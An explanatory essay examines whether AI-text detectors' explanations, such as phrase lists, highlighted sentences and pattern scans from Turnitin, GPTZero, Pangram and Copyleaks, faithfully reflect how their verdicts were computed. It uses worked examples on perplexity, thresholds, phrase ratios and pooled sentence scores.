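# Can You Trust an AI Detector's Explanation of Its Own Verdict?

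## What a detector's verdict is and what counts as an explanation of it

An AI-text detector is a classifier that judges whether a person or an AI model wrote a text. Schools, journals and conferences buy access to detectors from vendors such as Turnitin, GPTZero and Pangram, and some act on the result without much further inquiry. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Nakajima and Mizuno, 2026) reports that the AI conference NeurIPS ran Pangram's detector on every submission to its 2026 position paper track and rejected 178 of them (18.4%) without review. Outsiders can submit a text to these detectors and read the result, but they cannot inspect the code, weights or training data.

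Suppose a student hands in an essay and a detector's report gives the verdict "AI-generated" with a score of 87%. The report highlights four sentences and lists three "AI phrases" from the essay, including "plays a crucial role". The student says she wrote every word, and asks her teacher whether those sentences and phrases are the reasons for the verdict. The teacher can't tell from the report. The answer depends on how the detector computed its score and how the vendor produced the highlights and the list, which may come from a separate computation.

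### Two families of detector

Statistical detectors compute a quantity that somebody defined in advance. The best known is perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a given language model. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the tokens before it. For a text of N tokens, the perplexity is

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right)$$

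which is the same as one divided by the geometric mean of the token probabilities. Predictable text scores low, and a perplexity detector treats a low score as a sign of AI writing, because language models tend to pick probable words.

*Why Perplexity and Burstiness Fail to Detect AI* (Emi, 2025) illustrates perplexity with someone who eats a bowl of soup for lunch and someone who eats a bowl of spiders. If a model gives the four tokens of "a bowl of soup" the (invented) probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.4, their product is 0.04, and the perplexity is the fourth root of 1/0.04, about 2.2. Replacing "soup" with "spiders", which has a probability of 0.0001, lowers the product to 0.00001 and raises the perplexity to about 17.8.

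The formula adds up logarithms, so anyone with access to the model can explain a passage's score exactly by calculating how much each token contributed. In the second version, which scored 17.8, "spiders" contributes 9.2 of the total of 11.5, or 80%.

The simplest of the other statistical detectors, as *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) describes it, uses the average log-likelihood of the text, which is the negative logarithm of its perplexity. Some detectors also measure burstiness, which is how much the perplexity varies across a document, on the theory that people mix predictable and unusual sentences more than machines do. DetectGPT, an academic method, replaces words with alternatives suggested by a language model and measures how much the probability of the text changes.

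Perplexity detectors can wrongly flag human writing that is predictable for reasons unrelated to AI. Emi points out that they flag the Declaration of Independence because it appears so often in language models' training data that the models can predict nearly every word. They also flag too many essays by English learners, who have a smaller vocabulary. Emi works for Pangram, which sells the competing kind of detector, but the problem with the Declaration follows from the perplexity formula and doesn't depend on his word.

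The competing kind of detector is a neural network trained on texts labelled "human" or "AI". It turns a text into numbers, passes them through many layers of arithmetic and outputs a score. During training, a program compares each score with the correct label and changes the weights (the adjustable numbers in those layers) so that the error shrinks a little, repeating this over a very large number of texts. Nobody chooses which features of the text the network uses. What it learns is spread across all of its millions of weights, and no single weight stands for "predictable wording" or "stiff transitions".

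Emi and Spero (2024) describe one version of the process in *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*. They ran a first version of the classifier on a pool of about 28 million human documents. Wherever it mistook a human text for AI, they added that text to the training set, along with an AI-written counterpart of closely matching content. Then they trained again on these harder cases. Turnitin (2024) also chose a trained network, arguing that hand-picked measures such as perplexity and burstiness miss many subtler patterns.

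A network trained this way will use anything that separates the two sets of text, including accidents of how they were collected. *GPTZero* (Adam, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a technical report from the vendor of that name, gives an example from a dataset of scientific papers. The human text is all lower case with stray spaces around the punctuation, while the AI text has normal capitals and spacing. A classifier could do very well on that dataset by looking only at the spaces. Such a feature is called a shortcut. GPTZero removes the shortcuts it finds before training, but there may be others it hasn't found.

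### From score to verdict

What the network puts out is a number, and somebody has to decide which numbers count as an accusation. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, set this out formally. Let *s* be the score, between 0 and 1, and τ the threshold. The detector labels the text AI when *s* ≥ τ, and two error rates follow:

- the false positive rate, Pr[*s* ≥ τ | a person wrote the text]
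- the false negative rate, Pr[*s* < τ | an AI model wrote the text]

Raising the threshold τ never increases the false positive rate and never decreases the false negative rate. No setting is neutral, because the choice depends on how much worse it is to falsely accuse someone than to miss AI-written text.

So the threshold is part of the reason for a verdict. If the student's 87% is a score of 0.87, a detector with a threshold of 0.5 would label her essay AI-generated, and one with a threshold of 0.9 would label the same essay human. A list of phrases can't show the threshold's effect. Vendors do not disclose their thresholds through the interfaces that Jabarian and Imas used. Detectors also score on different scales, so 0.87 from one vendor can't be compared with 0.87 from another.

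A detector's score can be ambiguous. Adam and colleagues note that a 50% score from a detector that chooses only between "human" and "AI" might mean that AI certainly wrote half the document, or that there is a 50% chance AI wrote all of it. GPTZero avoids this ambiguity by computing separate probabilities for "human", "AI" and "mixed". Turnitin scores each sentence and labels the document AI-generated if more than 20% of the sentences exceed a set threshold. It chose both cutoffs to keep the false positive rate for whole documents below 1%.

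### Faithful and plausible explanations

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a verdict that a separate step produces, after or alongside the computation of the verdict. A perplexity detector can show where its number came from without one. A neural detector computes its verdict through a long series of multiplications that would mean nothing to a teacher, so any readable account has to come from a further procedure.

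Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction, and plausible if people find it convincing. An explanation can be plausible without being at all faithful. Their example is a system whose developers added a component that writes explanations and trained it on explanations written by people. Its output will read well, but nothing guarantees that it has any connection to the prediction.

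They consider a plausible but unfaithful explanation potentially the worst case. Their example is a judge who reads a model's forecast of reoffending and assumes that the attached reasons produced the forecast. The same problem can arise on a smaller scale in a misconduct hearing, where the student spends her time defending four sentences even though the score may have come from somewhere else in the essay.

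So a teacher who reads the highlighted sentences and agrees that they sound like a chatbot is checking the explanation's plausibility, not its faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who could judge whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. Showing that users make better decisions with explanations doesn't establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the verdicts with sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the particular words and marks were chosen at random.

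An experiment on the detector can test its explanation. A deletion test removes the parts of the text that the explanation identifies as important and compares the change in score with the change from removing other parts. If the four highlighted sentences are removed and the score stays at 87%, those sentences alone were not responsible for the score. Jacovi and Goldberg caution that such tests assume each part of a text contributes independently of the rest, which is often untrue of language.

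They also doubt that perfect faithfulness is attainable. An explanation short enough to read leaves out most of what the network did, so it will be wrong for some inputs. They would prefer to ask how faithful an explanation is and for which inputs. Six years later, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, calls faithfulness an open validation problem, because researchers can measure it only through proxies and the conclusions can vary by task or model.

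### Three questions that an explanation may answer

The student asked for the reasons. The material in a detector's report may answer any of these questions:

- What did this verdict depend on?
- Which passages score high?
- How does AI text differ from human text in general?

Only an answer to the question of dependence would tell her what she wants to know. The question is whether the score would have fallen without this sentence, and by how much. Methods that try to answer it give each word or sentence a number, called an attribution, for its contribution to the score. There are several competing formulas for calculating attributions.

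A sentence's high score doesn't show that the verdict depended on that sentence. If an essay has twenty sentences that each score 0.9, deleting any one leaves nineteen that still support the verdict. Adam and colleagues acknowledge that GPTZero's own sentence scores "do not provide the relative importance of each sentence", and the company built a separate feature to estimate importance.

The list of AI phrases answers the general question of how AI and human writing differ across large collections of text. GPTZero's *Discover the most common AI vocabulary words* describes comparing millions of AI texts with similar human documents to find phrases that AI uses at least two to three times as often. If a phrase appears in 3% of AI essays and 1% of human ones (invented figures), it qualifies for the list, but about three of every 300 human-written essays will also contain it.

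Pangram says that once its detector has judged a document to be AI-generated, the software performs a second scan for common AI phrases. The results of that scan therefore can't have influenced the verdict. The phrases themselves might have, since the network trained on similar material and could well have picked up on them, but the scan doesn't test whether it did. If the scan runs only after an AI verdict, readers never see the same phrases listed beside an essay that the detector cleared, so the list looks more damning than it should.

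People understandably mistake the list of phrases for the reasons for the verdict. The list appears next to the verdict, under a heading with "AI" in it, and every phrase on it is in the essay.

An explanation can fail to match the verdict for reasons other than being calculated separately. The description of the method can be out of date. The September 2025 version of GPTZero's *How do I interpret burstiness or perplexity?* still presented two measures as current, though GPTZero later said it had dropped them in autumn 2023. The explanation can also be an approximation. For example, it may come from a surrogate model, a simpler model trained to imitate the detector, which will disagree with the detector on some texts.

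Turnitin scores overlapping windows of a few hundred words and pools the results, giving each sentence a weighted average of the windows it falls in, so a sentence may be highlighted partly because of its neighbours. GPTZero passes its document probabilities through a remapping step that turns low-confidence "AI" and "mixed" predictions into "human", to limit false accusations. An explanation computed before that step would account for a number that the user never sees. A vendor could also deliberately hide what its detector relies on. For example, if a detector relied on errors typical of second-language writers, its vendor could attach an explanation that doesn't mention them.

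### Accuracy is a separate matter

The verdict may still be right. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026), which has a co-author from Pangram, found that the general-purpose language model Claude Opus 5.5 was about as accurate on prose as Pangram 4.1, which flagged none of 9,687 human documents. Opus 5.5 cited a date in the text as evidence in 9.5% of its explanations of fully human texts. Yet when the researchers changed every year in 190 dated documents to 2026, at most four of its verdicts on prose changed, no more than when they reran the same prompt. So for nearly all of those documents, the verdict did not depend on the date, even though a date sounds like reasonable evidence. The date may still have decided the verdict in a few.

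An explanation can also be faithful when the verdict is wrong. When a perplexity detector flags the Declaration of Independence as AI-generated and reports low perplexity as the reason, that is exactly why it flagged the text, even though people wrote the document in 1776.

A low error rate therefore gives the teacher reason to take the verdict seriously, but not to tell the student that those four sentences produced it. Pangram concedes part of this in *AI Education*, which says that human experts can expand on why they judged a text as they did, while Pangram's detector, though more accurate, "is unable to contextualize the text".

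## Vendors' documents: the features said to explain a verdict

A teacher who wants to know how a flagged essay got its score will probably start with the vendor's website. Vendors publish help articles, product announcements and occasionally a technical report. Because the detectors are secret, most public knowledge of them comes from these pages. In particular, a reader can often work out from the pages whether the features in an explanation were used to calculate the verdict.

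### GPTZero's perplexity and burstiness

GPTZero began as a perplexity detector. In *Perplexity, burstiness, and statistical AI detection*, its founder, Tian, describes the first model, which went public in January 2023, as a statistical one that turned words into numbers and calculated from there. For that model, "your text had low perplexity" was a real reason for a verdict.

More than two and a half years later, GPTZero was still giving the same reason. In a help article dated 11 September 2025, it wrote that perplexity and burstiness "are used by our detector" alongside several other features, and that they partly explain its decisions. It added that text with a perplexity above 85 is more likely than not to have a human author, and that burstiness has no set threshold. A copy saved on 30 April 2026 still had this text.

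In a correction at the top of the version dated 24 July 2026, GPTZero wrote that it had used neither measure since autumn 2023, when it moved to deep learning. By the company's own dating, the September 2025 article was about two years out of date, and it stayed up for at least seven more months. GPTZero added "Before autumn 2023" to one sentence further down and changed a verb near the end, but left most of the old text in the present tense, including a line about how "one aspect of GPTZero's algorithm" measures perplexity. Readers who skip the correction will therefore find the old explanation presented as current.

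This could all have happened without bad faith, simply because nobody revised the page. The September date may not mean that anybody reviewed the article that month, because GPTZero's help page about a change it made in December 2023 and its page about the January 2024 interface have the same date. That looks like a bulk update of the whole help centre.

GPTZero's other pages from the period are inconsistent with the help article and sometimes with each other. By February 2026 its technology page described an "end-to-end deep learning approach", which normally means a network that turns text into a score with no hand-defined measures in between. The technical report that Adam and colleagues published the same month also describes a deep learning detector. The report mentions perplexity in its account of how the team generates deceptive texts to train the detector, swapping words only when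 this doesn't raise the perplexity much. Using perplexity to prepare training texts doesn't make the perplexity of a student's essay part of her score.

Barlow's *How AI Content Detectors Work To Check For AI* gives both accounts on one page. It says that GPTZero adopted deep learning in autumn 2023, then calls perplexity a key indicator of AI text and describes a system with seven components. The body of Tian's article also counts perplexity and burstiness among seven indicators in an "upgraded" model, but a notice later added above it says that GPTZero no longer uses them. GPTZero's *Write Intelligently Not Artificially*, in a copy stored in April 2026, is more carefully worded. It says that AI detectors in general look for the two measures, and attributes "hundreds of factors" to GPTZero's own model. The same page claims that GPTZero is the only detector that explains "exactly why text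 is AI" in natural language.

The pages define burstiness differently. The help article defines it as how much perplexity varies over a document. The page for writers defines it as variation in sentence length and style, and Barlow's *AI Detection Glossary* defines it as variation in sentence length and structure. Variation in perplexity is not the same as variation in sentence length, because an essay can alternate long and short sentences that are all equally predictable.

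Suppose the flagged student had found the help article in April 2026 and tried to defend herself with it. She would have had to measure her essay's perplexity, which depends on the language model used, and the article doesn't name one. If she had picked a model anyway and got 110, she could have pointed out that this is well above 85, but her defense would have applied to a detector that GPTZero had retired before she wrote the essay.

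The explanation was roughly faithful in early 2023, but it stopped being so when the company replaced the model and left the text unchanged. So a help page is only useful if the reader knows which version of the detector it describes, and the September 2025 article doesn't name a version.

The July notice rules out perplexity as a number that the detector calculates and feeds into its verdict. But the neural network could still have learned to respond to predictable wording, which is common in AI text. In that case, "your essay was too predictable" might still be partly true, by accident. Only tests on the detector could settle that. Outside researchers have run some on the figures that GPTZero displays, and a later section covers those tests.

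GPTZero's technology page also describes a step that a list of the essay's features would not show. To reduce false accusations against people writing in a second language, GPTZero trained a model to predict whether a text probably comes from such a writer, and it passes that prediction to the detector. The student's score may therefore depend partly on whether the software classified her essay as a native speaker's.

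### Pangram's AI Phrases

Pangram never offered perplexity as a reason, but in February 2025 it launched AI Phrases, the second scan that runs after an AI verdict. According to Pangram's announcement, the company trains its detector on tens of millions of human and AI documents. Separately, its staff compare how often n-grams appear in the human and AI documents (an n-gram is a run of *n* consecutive words, so "plays a crucial role" is a 4-gram). They add the phrases that are far more common in the AI documents to the tool.

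*Walking Through AI's Most Overused Phrases* (Masrour, 2025) gives ratios of 294,000 for "As an AI language model", 30,000 for "faced numerous challenges" and 3,000 for "important to note". The first is unsurprising because chatbots used to write it when they turned down a request, but plenty of people have written the other two. Ratios this large must rest on very few human examples. If "faced numerous challenges" occurred 100 times in the human collection, it would have to occur three million times in an AI collection of the same size. With so few human examples, a handful more could halve the ratio, so the difference between 30,000 and 15,000 means little.

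Pangram presented the tool as a way to help explain verdicts. According to the announcement, knowing which phrases AI overuses helps users see the likely reasons for a verdict and share them with others. The company wanted users to know both whether a text is AI-generated and "how we can tell".

Sixteen months later, Masrour, Thai and Emi (2026) wrote in *Seeing in Pangram Space* that the phrases "are not directly used as features for the model", and that Pangram uses no perplexity, burstiness or manual feature extraction. Masrour also wrote the 2025 announcement, so this account comes from the person who presented the tool. The three then examine the model's internal layers to find out what it does use, an experiment covered in a later section. They hope the research will lead to, among other things, "clearer explanations for individual Pangram results".

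The word "directly" means that the phrases may still have influenced the verdict somewhat, and Pangram's general explainer counts the visible habits of AI writing as one signal among hundreds of thousands. But the network does not receive the list of phrases, and the ratio next to a phrase describes Pangram's document collections. The ratio would be the same whether the phrase had raised the student's score a lot, hardly changed it, or lowered it.

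A vendor's documents can establish little more than that one calculation is separate from another. These do so convincingly, since a company has little to gain by writing that its explanatory feature isn't part of its model. They don't show how far the two agree in practice. The network might respond strongly to nearly every phrase on the list, because both come from the same collections of text, and then the list would be a decent guide to the verdict even though it had no part in it. The network might also respond to few of them. Neither the announcement nor the June article reports a deletion test, which would settle the question.

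### Copyleaks' frequency counts

Copyleaks, which sells detection to schools and businesses, makes a stronger claim than Pangram about the phrases it shows. In October 2024 it launched its phrase tool, called AI Insights, which it presented as a move from a "black box" to an "open box" (Copyleaks, 2024). According to the press release, the company identifies AI text using phrase frequencies and dozens of other signals. If that is accurate, the phrases are inputs to the verdict, but the release does not indicate how much weight they have.

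In May 2025 Copyleaks renamed the tool AI Phrases. Kron-Piatek, an instructional designer at Canisius University, told colleagues that it worked exactly as before and that the new name made it easier to understand what it measures. The new name is more accurate, since the tool shows teachers phrases, while "Insights" suggests a look inside the detector.

The tool is now half of a feature called AI Logic, which Copyleaks' *AI Logic for LMS Is Here* advertises to schools as the answer to "Why was this flagged?" For programmers, Copyleaks' *AI Logic*, a page of technical documentation, shows a sample of the data that the software returns. The sample contains eight phrases. For each one there is a position in the text, a length, an "aiCount" and a "humanCount". The first phrase is four words long, with an AI count of 15.9636 and a human count of 0.8076:

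$$\frac{15.9636}{0.8076} \approx 19.8$$

So the phrase is about twenty times as common in Copyleaks' AI text as in its human text. The ratios for the other seven run from about 14 to about 45. The documentation doesn't give the unit for the counts, but they have four decimal places, so they are presumably rates, perhaps per million words or documents. The unit doesn't affect the ratio as long as both counts use the same one.

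The ratio of 19.8 would mean odds of about twenty to one that AI wrote the essay only if AI wrote half of all essays. If AI wrote one essay in ten, the odds before looking at the phrase are 1 to 9. If we treat the ratio as the strength of the phrase as evidence, and ignore everything else in the essay, the odds become 19.8 to 9, or a probability of about 69%. If AI wrote only one essay in a hundred, the probability is about 17%.

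St. Petersburg College's *Copyleaks AI Logic, AI Source Match*, a guide for teachers, gives the example of the phrase "understanding these differences is essential for", which has a ratio of 733. The guide warns that such a ratio compares how often AI and people use the phrase, and doesn't mean that AI is the more likely author wherever it appears. University of Illinois Springfield also warns its staff that Copyleaks flags phrases that are common in technical and professional writing. For a lab report, the relevant comparison would be with other lab reports, but neither the sample data nor the ratio on the screen shows what kind of human writing Copyleaks used.

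Nothing in the sample connects a phrase to the score, so a reader can't tell how far, if at all, the score would fall without the first phrase. In its documentation, the vendor also promises a breakdown of "AI and human-like patterns", but all eight phrases in the sample lean towards AI. If an essay scores 87%, the explanation should also include whatever kept the score from reaching 100%.

In February 2026 Copyleaks gave teachers a filter that hides phrases below a strength they choose. LeTourneau University's *Copyleaks update February 2026* (2026) tells staff that the filter "does not change the overall AI Score". On its own this is weak evidence that the phrases have no effect on the score. Hiding a phrase in the report doesn't delete it from the essay, so the score should stay the same even if the phrase contributed to it. But the filter does make the list of phrases depend on the viewer's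 settings. Two teachers could open the same essay with the same 87% score and see three phrases and fifteen phrases respectively, with no basis for treating one list rather than the other as the reasons for the verdict. Canisius University describes the control as a way to highlight the content most likely to be AI-generated, which is the reading that the St. Petersburg guide warns against.

Copyleaks' *AI Source Match* describes the other half of AI Logic, which searches the internet for pages that match the submission and then runs AI detection on those pages. The feature is off by default. Unlike a phrase ratio, a match is something a teacher can check herself, by opening the page and comparing it with the submission.

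The claim that AI wrote the matching page, however, is just a second verdict from Copyleaks' detector. The St. Petersburg guide calls such pages "confirmed" AI content, while the company's documentation refers only to likelihood. If the detector tends to mistake stiff, formal prose for AI, it may flag both a stiff, formal web page and the student's paraphrase of it, and the second mistake will look like confirmation of the first. The college also foresees that a student may get a high AI score for citing a legitimate-looking source that Copyleaks judges to be written by AI.

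### GPTZero's AI Patterns

GPTZero calls its phrase list AI Vocabulary. Chen's *10 Phrases Most Overused by AI* gives a ratio of 182 for "play a significant role in shaping" and its variants with "crucial", so the student's "plays a crucial role" is near the top of the list. Chen also warns that a marked phrase, unlike a result from the detector, doesn't necessarily mean AI generated the text.

Chen describes the comparison in two different ways. In one place, she says GPTZero compares documents from AI models with human writing. In another, she says the phrase is more common in "AI-classified texts". If that means texts the detector had labelled AI, the ratio would show which phrases tend to accompany an AI verdict. That is closer to what the student wants to know, though a phrase can accompany a verdict without contributing to it. But the second description is probably just loose wording,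 since the first is more natural and is the one GPTZero gives elsewhere.

In 2026 GPTZero moved from phrases to habits of style. Thomas, in *Introducing AI Patterns*, describes a tool that looks for ten patterns, including "Everything in Threes", "Phantom Experts" (claims that cite unnamed authorities), "Overblown Importance" and "Not just X, but Y". GPTZero took its initial list from a guide Wikipedia uses to spot undisclosed AI text. The company then measured how much more often each pattern occurs in AI documents than in matching human ones, using essays, academic writing, social media, Wikipedia and fiction.

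When a user starts a pattern scan, the software finds sentences that match one of the ten patterns and generates a plain-language explanation for each match. Thomas doesn't describe how it decides that a sentence matches. A text search would be enough to find "As an AI language model", but deciding that a sentence makes an ordinary event sound too important takes something closer to a reader's judgement. The software may therefore use another model for this, with its own error rate.

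The list comes from Wikipedia's editors and describes what they find suspicious in an encyclopedia article. They don't know what GPTZero's network responds to, and they weren't trying to describe it. The pattern "Name Dropping", for instance, covers sentences that pile up mentions of press coverage to make a subject look notable. Such sentences are a common problem in encyclopedia articles about companies, but they seem unlikely to come up much in a student's essay on *Macbeth*. Whether they affect a GPTZero score is unknown.

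GPTZero adjusted the list in one way to suit its detector, by leaving out formatting patterns. It did so partly because it regards formatting as a matter of presentation. Thomas adds that the company also designed the detector to avoid basing AI scores on formatting. If that design works, the tool's explanations at least won't attribute a verdict to bold type that had no effect on it.

Thomas acknowledges that a pattern "is not proof of AI authorship" and that users may find the same patterns in documents that GPTZero classifies as human. A teacher can therefore run the pattern scan on essays that the detector cleared, which Pangram's tool doesn't allow because it scans only after an AI verdict. If the cleared essays contain as many triplets and phantom experts as the flagged one, the patterns are poor evidence against the student who wrote it.

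But Thomas opens the article by saying that users want to know how a result "came to be", then introduces the tool as a way to understand what makes a document look AI-like and why. The second question is separate from the first and is about plausibility. Thomas does not report any test of whether rewriting the matched sentences changes the detector's score.

### An unexplained classifier

In the introduction to their technical report, Adam and colleagues criticize competing products for failing to explain the sentences "and corresponding features" that drive a prediction, and promise that GPTZero does better. For sentences, GPTZero has Deep Scan, the importance tool covered in the next section. The report has much less on features, which may be a gap, though it's hard to be sure. That material is in an appendix under the heading "Cloud Infrastructure", between a paragraph on server response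 times and a section about paraphrased text.

In the appendix, the team describes a second, much simpler classifier. They built it with XGBoost, which builds a long series of small decision trees (chains of yes-or-no questions about a text's features), each correcting the errors of the ones before it. They applied it to 2,000 texts, half human and half AI, from news, scientific writing, fiction and reviews. They tried different numbers and sizes of trees, picked the best model, and used it to rank the features by importance. That let them cut the list from about 200 features for each label to about 20. With "mined features", which the appendix doesn't list, the classifier reached about 90% accuracy.

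The appendix doesn't clearly state what this classifier is for. It could be the source of the features GPTZero shows users, a check that features chosen in some other way separate human from AI text, or an experiment that never went into the product. The phrase "features for each label" sounds like it refers to material for a display of AI and human traits, but this is a guess.

If GPTZero does use the simple classifier for explanations, the gap in accuracy would matter. The main detector scored between 98.7% and 99.9% on the report's English benchmarks. Suppose that, on the same set of texts, the detector got 99% right and the simple classifier 90%. With only two possible labels, they would disagree whenever exactly one of them was wrong, which would be on 9% to 11% of the texts. For those texts, the features that the simple classifier relied on would be reasons for the opposite verdict.

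Agreement on the other 90% wouldn't show much either, because two classifiers can give the same label for different reasons. The simple one might rely on stock phrases and the network on a subtle regularity in the punctuation. Surrogate models are trained on the detector's own outputs to address this problem. According to the appendix, the XGBoost classifier was trained to tell AI texts from human ones, and nothing there suggests that anyone trained it to imitate the detector.

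### Phrases as evidence in their own right

Vendors can reasonably reply that a phrase list doesn't need to be the reason for a verdict to be useful. On this view, it helps that the list is separate, because two separate methods that both point to AI make a stronger case than one.

Writing for Pangram, Emi (2025) argues in *How to collect evidence for an AI academic integrity case* that a detector's result should never stand alone when a student faces punishment. He recommends seven ways to gather more evidence, starting with looking for AI phrases. He grants that no single phrase proves anything, but says that many of them together are "very strong evidence" because they would be very unlikely to all appear by coincidence.

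How strong depends on how many phrases there are, and also on how many one would expect, which the tools' displays leave out. Take an invented list of 5,000 phrases. Each appears on average once in 10,000 human essays and twenty times as often in AI essays, much like the first phrase in the Copyleaks sample. A human essay will then contain 0.5 listed phrases on average, and an AI essay will contain 10. If the phrases turn up independently of one another, the number in an essay follows a Poisson distribution (the standard one for counts of rare events), and finding exactly *k* of them favours AI over a human author by a factor of

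$$\frac{P(k \mid \text{AI})}{P(k \mid \text{human})} = 20^{k}\,e^{-9.5}$$

The student's report listed three phrases. The formula gives a factor of 0.6 for a list of three, so it is slightly more typical of a human essay than of an AI one. An AI essay would be expected to contain about ten, and the absence of the others is evidence that she wrote the essay herself. Simply multiplying the ratios leaves out that evidence and gives 20 × 20 × 20, or 8,000 to 1 against her. With four phrases the factor is 12 in favour of AI, and with five it is 240.

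So Emi is right about clear-cut cases, where an essay is full of these phrases. Short lists can mislead because the large number beside each entry makes them look damning. Real figures would differ from these invented ones, and real phrases aren't independent. A person who writes "plays a crucial role" is more likely than most to write "it is important to note", so human essays will produce long lists more often than the formula predicts.

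The second opinion is also less independent than it sounds, because Pangram's phrase counts and its detector both come from the same collections of documents. Someone who naturally writes in that style may trigger both the detector and the phrase scan for the same reason, so a teacher who treats the two results as separate evidence is partly counting the same evidence twice.

Three of Emi's other suggestions also rely on how the essay reads: comparing it with the student's earlier work, comparing it with what ChatGPT writes, and asking more people for their opinion. His remaining three use other evidence: asking for notes, drafts and the document's revision history, checking whether the references exist, and asking the student to explain the harder parts. These checks can also mislead, and he mentions software that fakes a revision history by typing out a text at human speed. But a student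 who wrote every word herself can still show her drafts, even if her style resembles a chatbot's.

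## Vendors' documents: how sentences come to be highlighted

A highlighted sentence looks like better evidence than a phrase on a list because the colour seems to come from the detector itself, and often it does. But the colour may show the score of the surrounding passage, a separate prediction of who wrote the sentence, or an estimate of how much the sentence changed the document's score. Only the estimate is meant to answer the student's question about what the verdict depended on, and a teacher can't tell from the colour which of the three she is looking at.

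### Turnitin's pooled scores

Turnitin's 2024 system scores windows of about five to ten sentences, each starting one sentence after the window before it. It then gives each sentence a weighted average of the scores of the windows that contain it, and highlights the sentence if that average is above a threshold. Turnitin does not state the weights or the threshold.

Suppose a student writes sentences 1 to 10 of an essay and ChatGPT writes sentences 11 to 20. Take five-sentence windows, equal weights and a threshold of 0.6 (all the numbers here are invented). Sentence 10, the last one that the student wrote, falls in these windows:

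| Window | AI-written sentences in it | Window score |
|---|---|---|
| 6–10 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 7–11 | 1 | 0.40 |
| 8–12 | 2 | 0.80 |
| 9–13 | 3 | 0.95 |
| 10–14 | 4 | 0.99 |

$$\frac{0.05+0.40+0.80+0.95+0.99}{5} \approx 0.64$$

The software highlights the sentence, although the student wrote it. It does not highlight sentence 9, which averages 0.45. If she had written the second half as well, and every window had scored 0.05, the highlighted sentence would have scored 0.05 too. A run of stock phrases could also cause the software to highlight a plain sentence next to it, even in an essay the student wrote entirely without ChatGPT.

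Turnitin's early figures are consistent with this pooling. In May 2023, Turnitin (2023) estimated that people had written about 4 in every 100 highlighted sentences. Of those wrongly highlighted sentences, 54% were right next to real AI text, 26% were two sentences away and 10% were three away. Pooling would produce errors that become less common with distance, but this pattern doesn't prove that pooling caused them, because documents that mix human and AI writing may be hard to classify for other reasons too. The figures describe Turnitin's first model, which it replaced that December.

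When the window moves one sentence at a time, the first and last sentences of an essay each fall in only one window, so an odd score can't be averaged out. Turnitin found extra false positives at the start and end of documents. According to its release notes, *AI writing detection model*, it attributed them to generic introductions and conclusions and changed the detection logic to reduce them. A short essay may fit entirely in one window, in which case every sentence gets the same score and a highlight gives no information specific to the sentence it covers.

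Whether a sentence is highlighted also depends on how many other sentences score high. Since July 2024, Turnitin's reports have shown no score and no highlights when the result is between 1% and 19%. If five of an essay's 30 sentences are above the threshold, the result is 17% and the teacher sees no highlights. If a sixth sentence is also above it, the result is 20% and the report highlights all six.

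In October 2026 Turnitin changed the architecture of its English model to make it more accurate where a text switches between human and AI writing. The model now scores each sentence "in context with the surrounding text". This may have fixed much of the problem in the example above, but Turnitin gives no figures for the improvement, and the neighbouring sentences are still part of the input. Turnitin still warns in the same FAQ that short documents get "all or nothing" results because they form a single segment with no overlap. That warning appears to be left over from the old system. Turnitin doesn't rescore an essay unless somebody resubmits it, so a dispute about an essay from spring 2026 will usually involve highlights from the old system.

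### Whole passages at Copyleaks and Pangram

Copyleaks' marking appears to be coarser. Sheridan College, a customer, tells its staff in *Copyleaks* that the software divides a text into large sections and marks a whole section as AI if enough of it looks AI-generated. A marked section can therefore include the college's name or the assignment's title, which Sheridan says is expected and doesn't mean AI generated those words. Copyleaks also has three sensitivity levels, so it may mark a section at the highest level but not at the lowest.

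Pangram does more to find the boundaries. *Pangram 3.1* (Emi, Thai and colleagues, 2026) describes two passes over a long document. The software first scores overlapping windows of text, then uses smaller windows to rescore the places where the label is uncertain or changes. It assigns the window scores to sentences and groups neighbouring sentences with similar scores into spans. A further step merges similar windows and removes outliers, so a short human passage in the middle of AI text could disappear from the report even if its window scored low.

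Emi and his co-authors put the detector's resolution at about 75 words, or three or four ordinary sentences, and write that it can't separate human from AI text below that length. Two months later, Pangram promised in *What does your AI detection score mean?* (2026), a guide for teachers and editors, that highlighting shows "exactly which parts were made with AI". The two statements can't both be right, and the technical one is more believable, though it describes version 3.1 and Pangram has released newer versions since.

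### GPTZero's separate sentence scores

GPTZero's network has two sets of outputs, called heads, which share the layers beneath them. As Adam and colleagues describe it, the document head gives the probabilities of "human", "AI" and "mixed" for the whole text, and the sentence head gives each sentence its own probability of being AI. Training reduces a joint loss:

$$L = L_d + \alpha L_s$$

Here *L<sub>d</sub>* measures the document head's errors, *L<sub>s</sub>* measures the sentence head's errors, and α sets how heavily the sentence errors count. GPTZero has not disclosed the value of α.

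Both terms compare an output with the correct label, and neither compares the two heads' outputs with each other, so the heads can contradict each other. If an essay is 93% likely to be AI-written from start to finish, every sentence in it must be at least 93% likely to be AI-written. But the network could give the document 0.93 and one of its sentences 0.40, and the formula would add no penalty for the inconsistency. The heads probably agree most of the time, since they share most of their layers and learn from the same documents.

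Even if the sentence scores didn't contradict the verdict, they wouldn't determine it. Suppose ten sentences are each 93% likely to be AI-written. If whether AI wrote one sentence is independent of whether it wrote the others, the chance that it wrote all ten is 0.93<sup>10</sup>, or 48%. If AI wrote either all ten or none, the chance is 93%. The highlights would look the same in both cases.

Customers of K16 Solutions, which builds GPTZero into software for colleges, have noticed the mismatch. They ask why every sentence can be highlighted when the confidence is only 93%, and why none are when it is 4%. Gough's answer to both, in *AI Detection Submission Results*, is that the software scores each sentence separately from the document.

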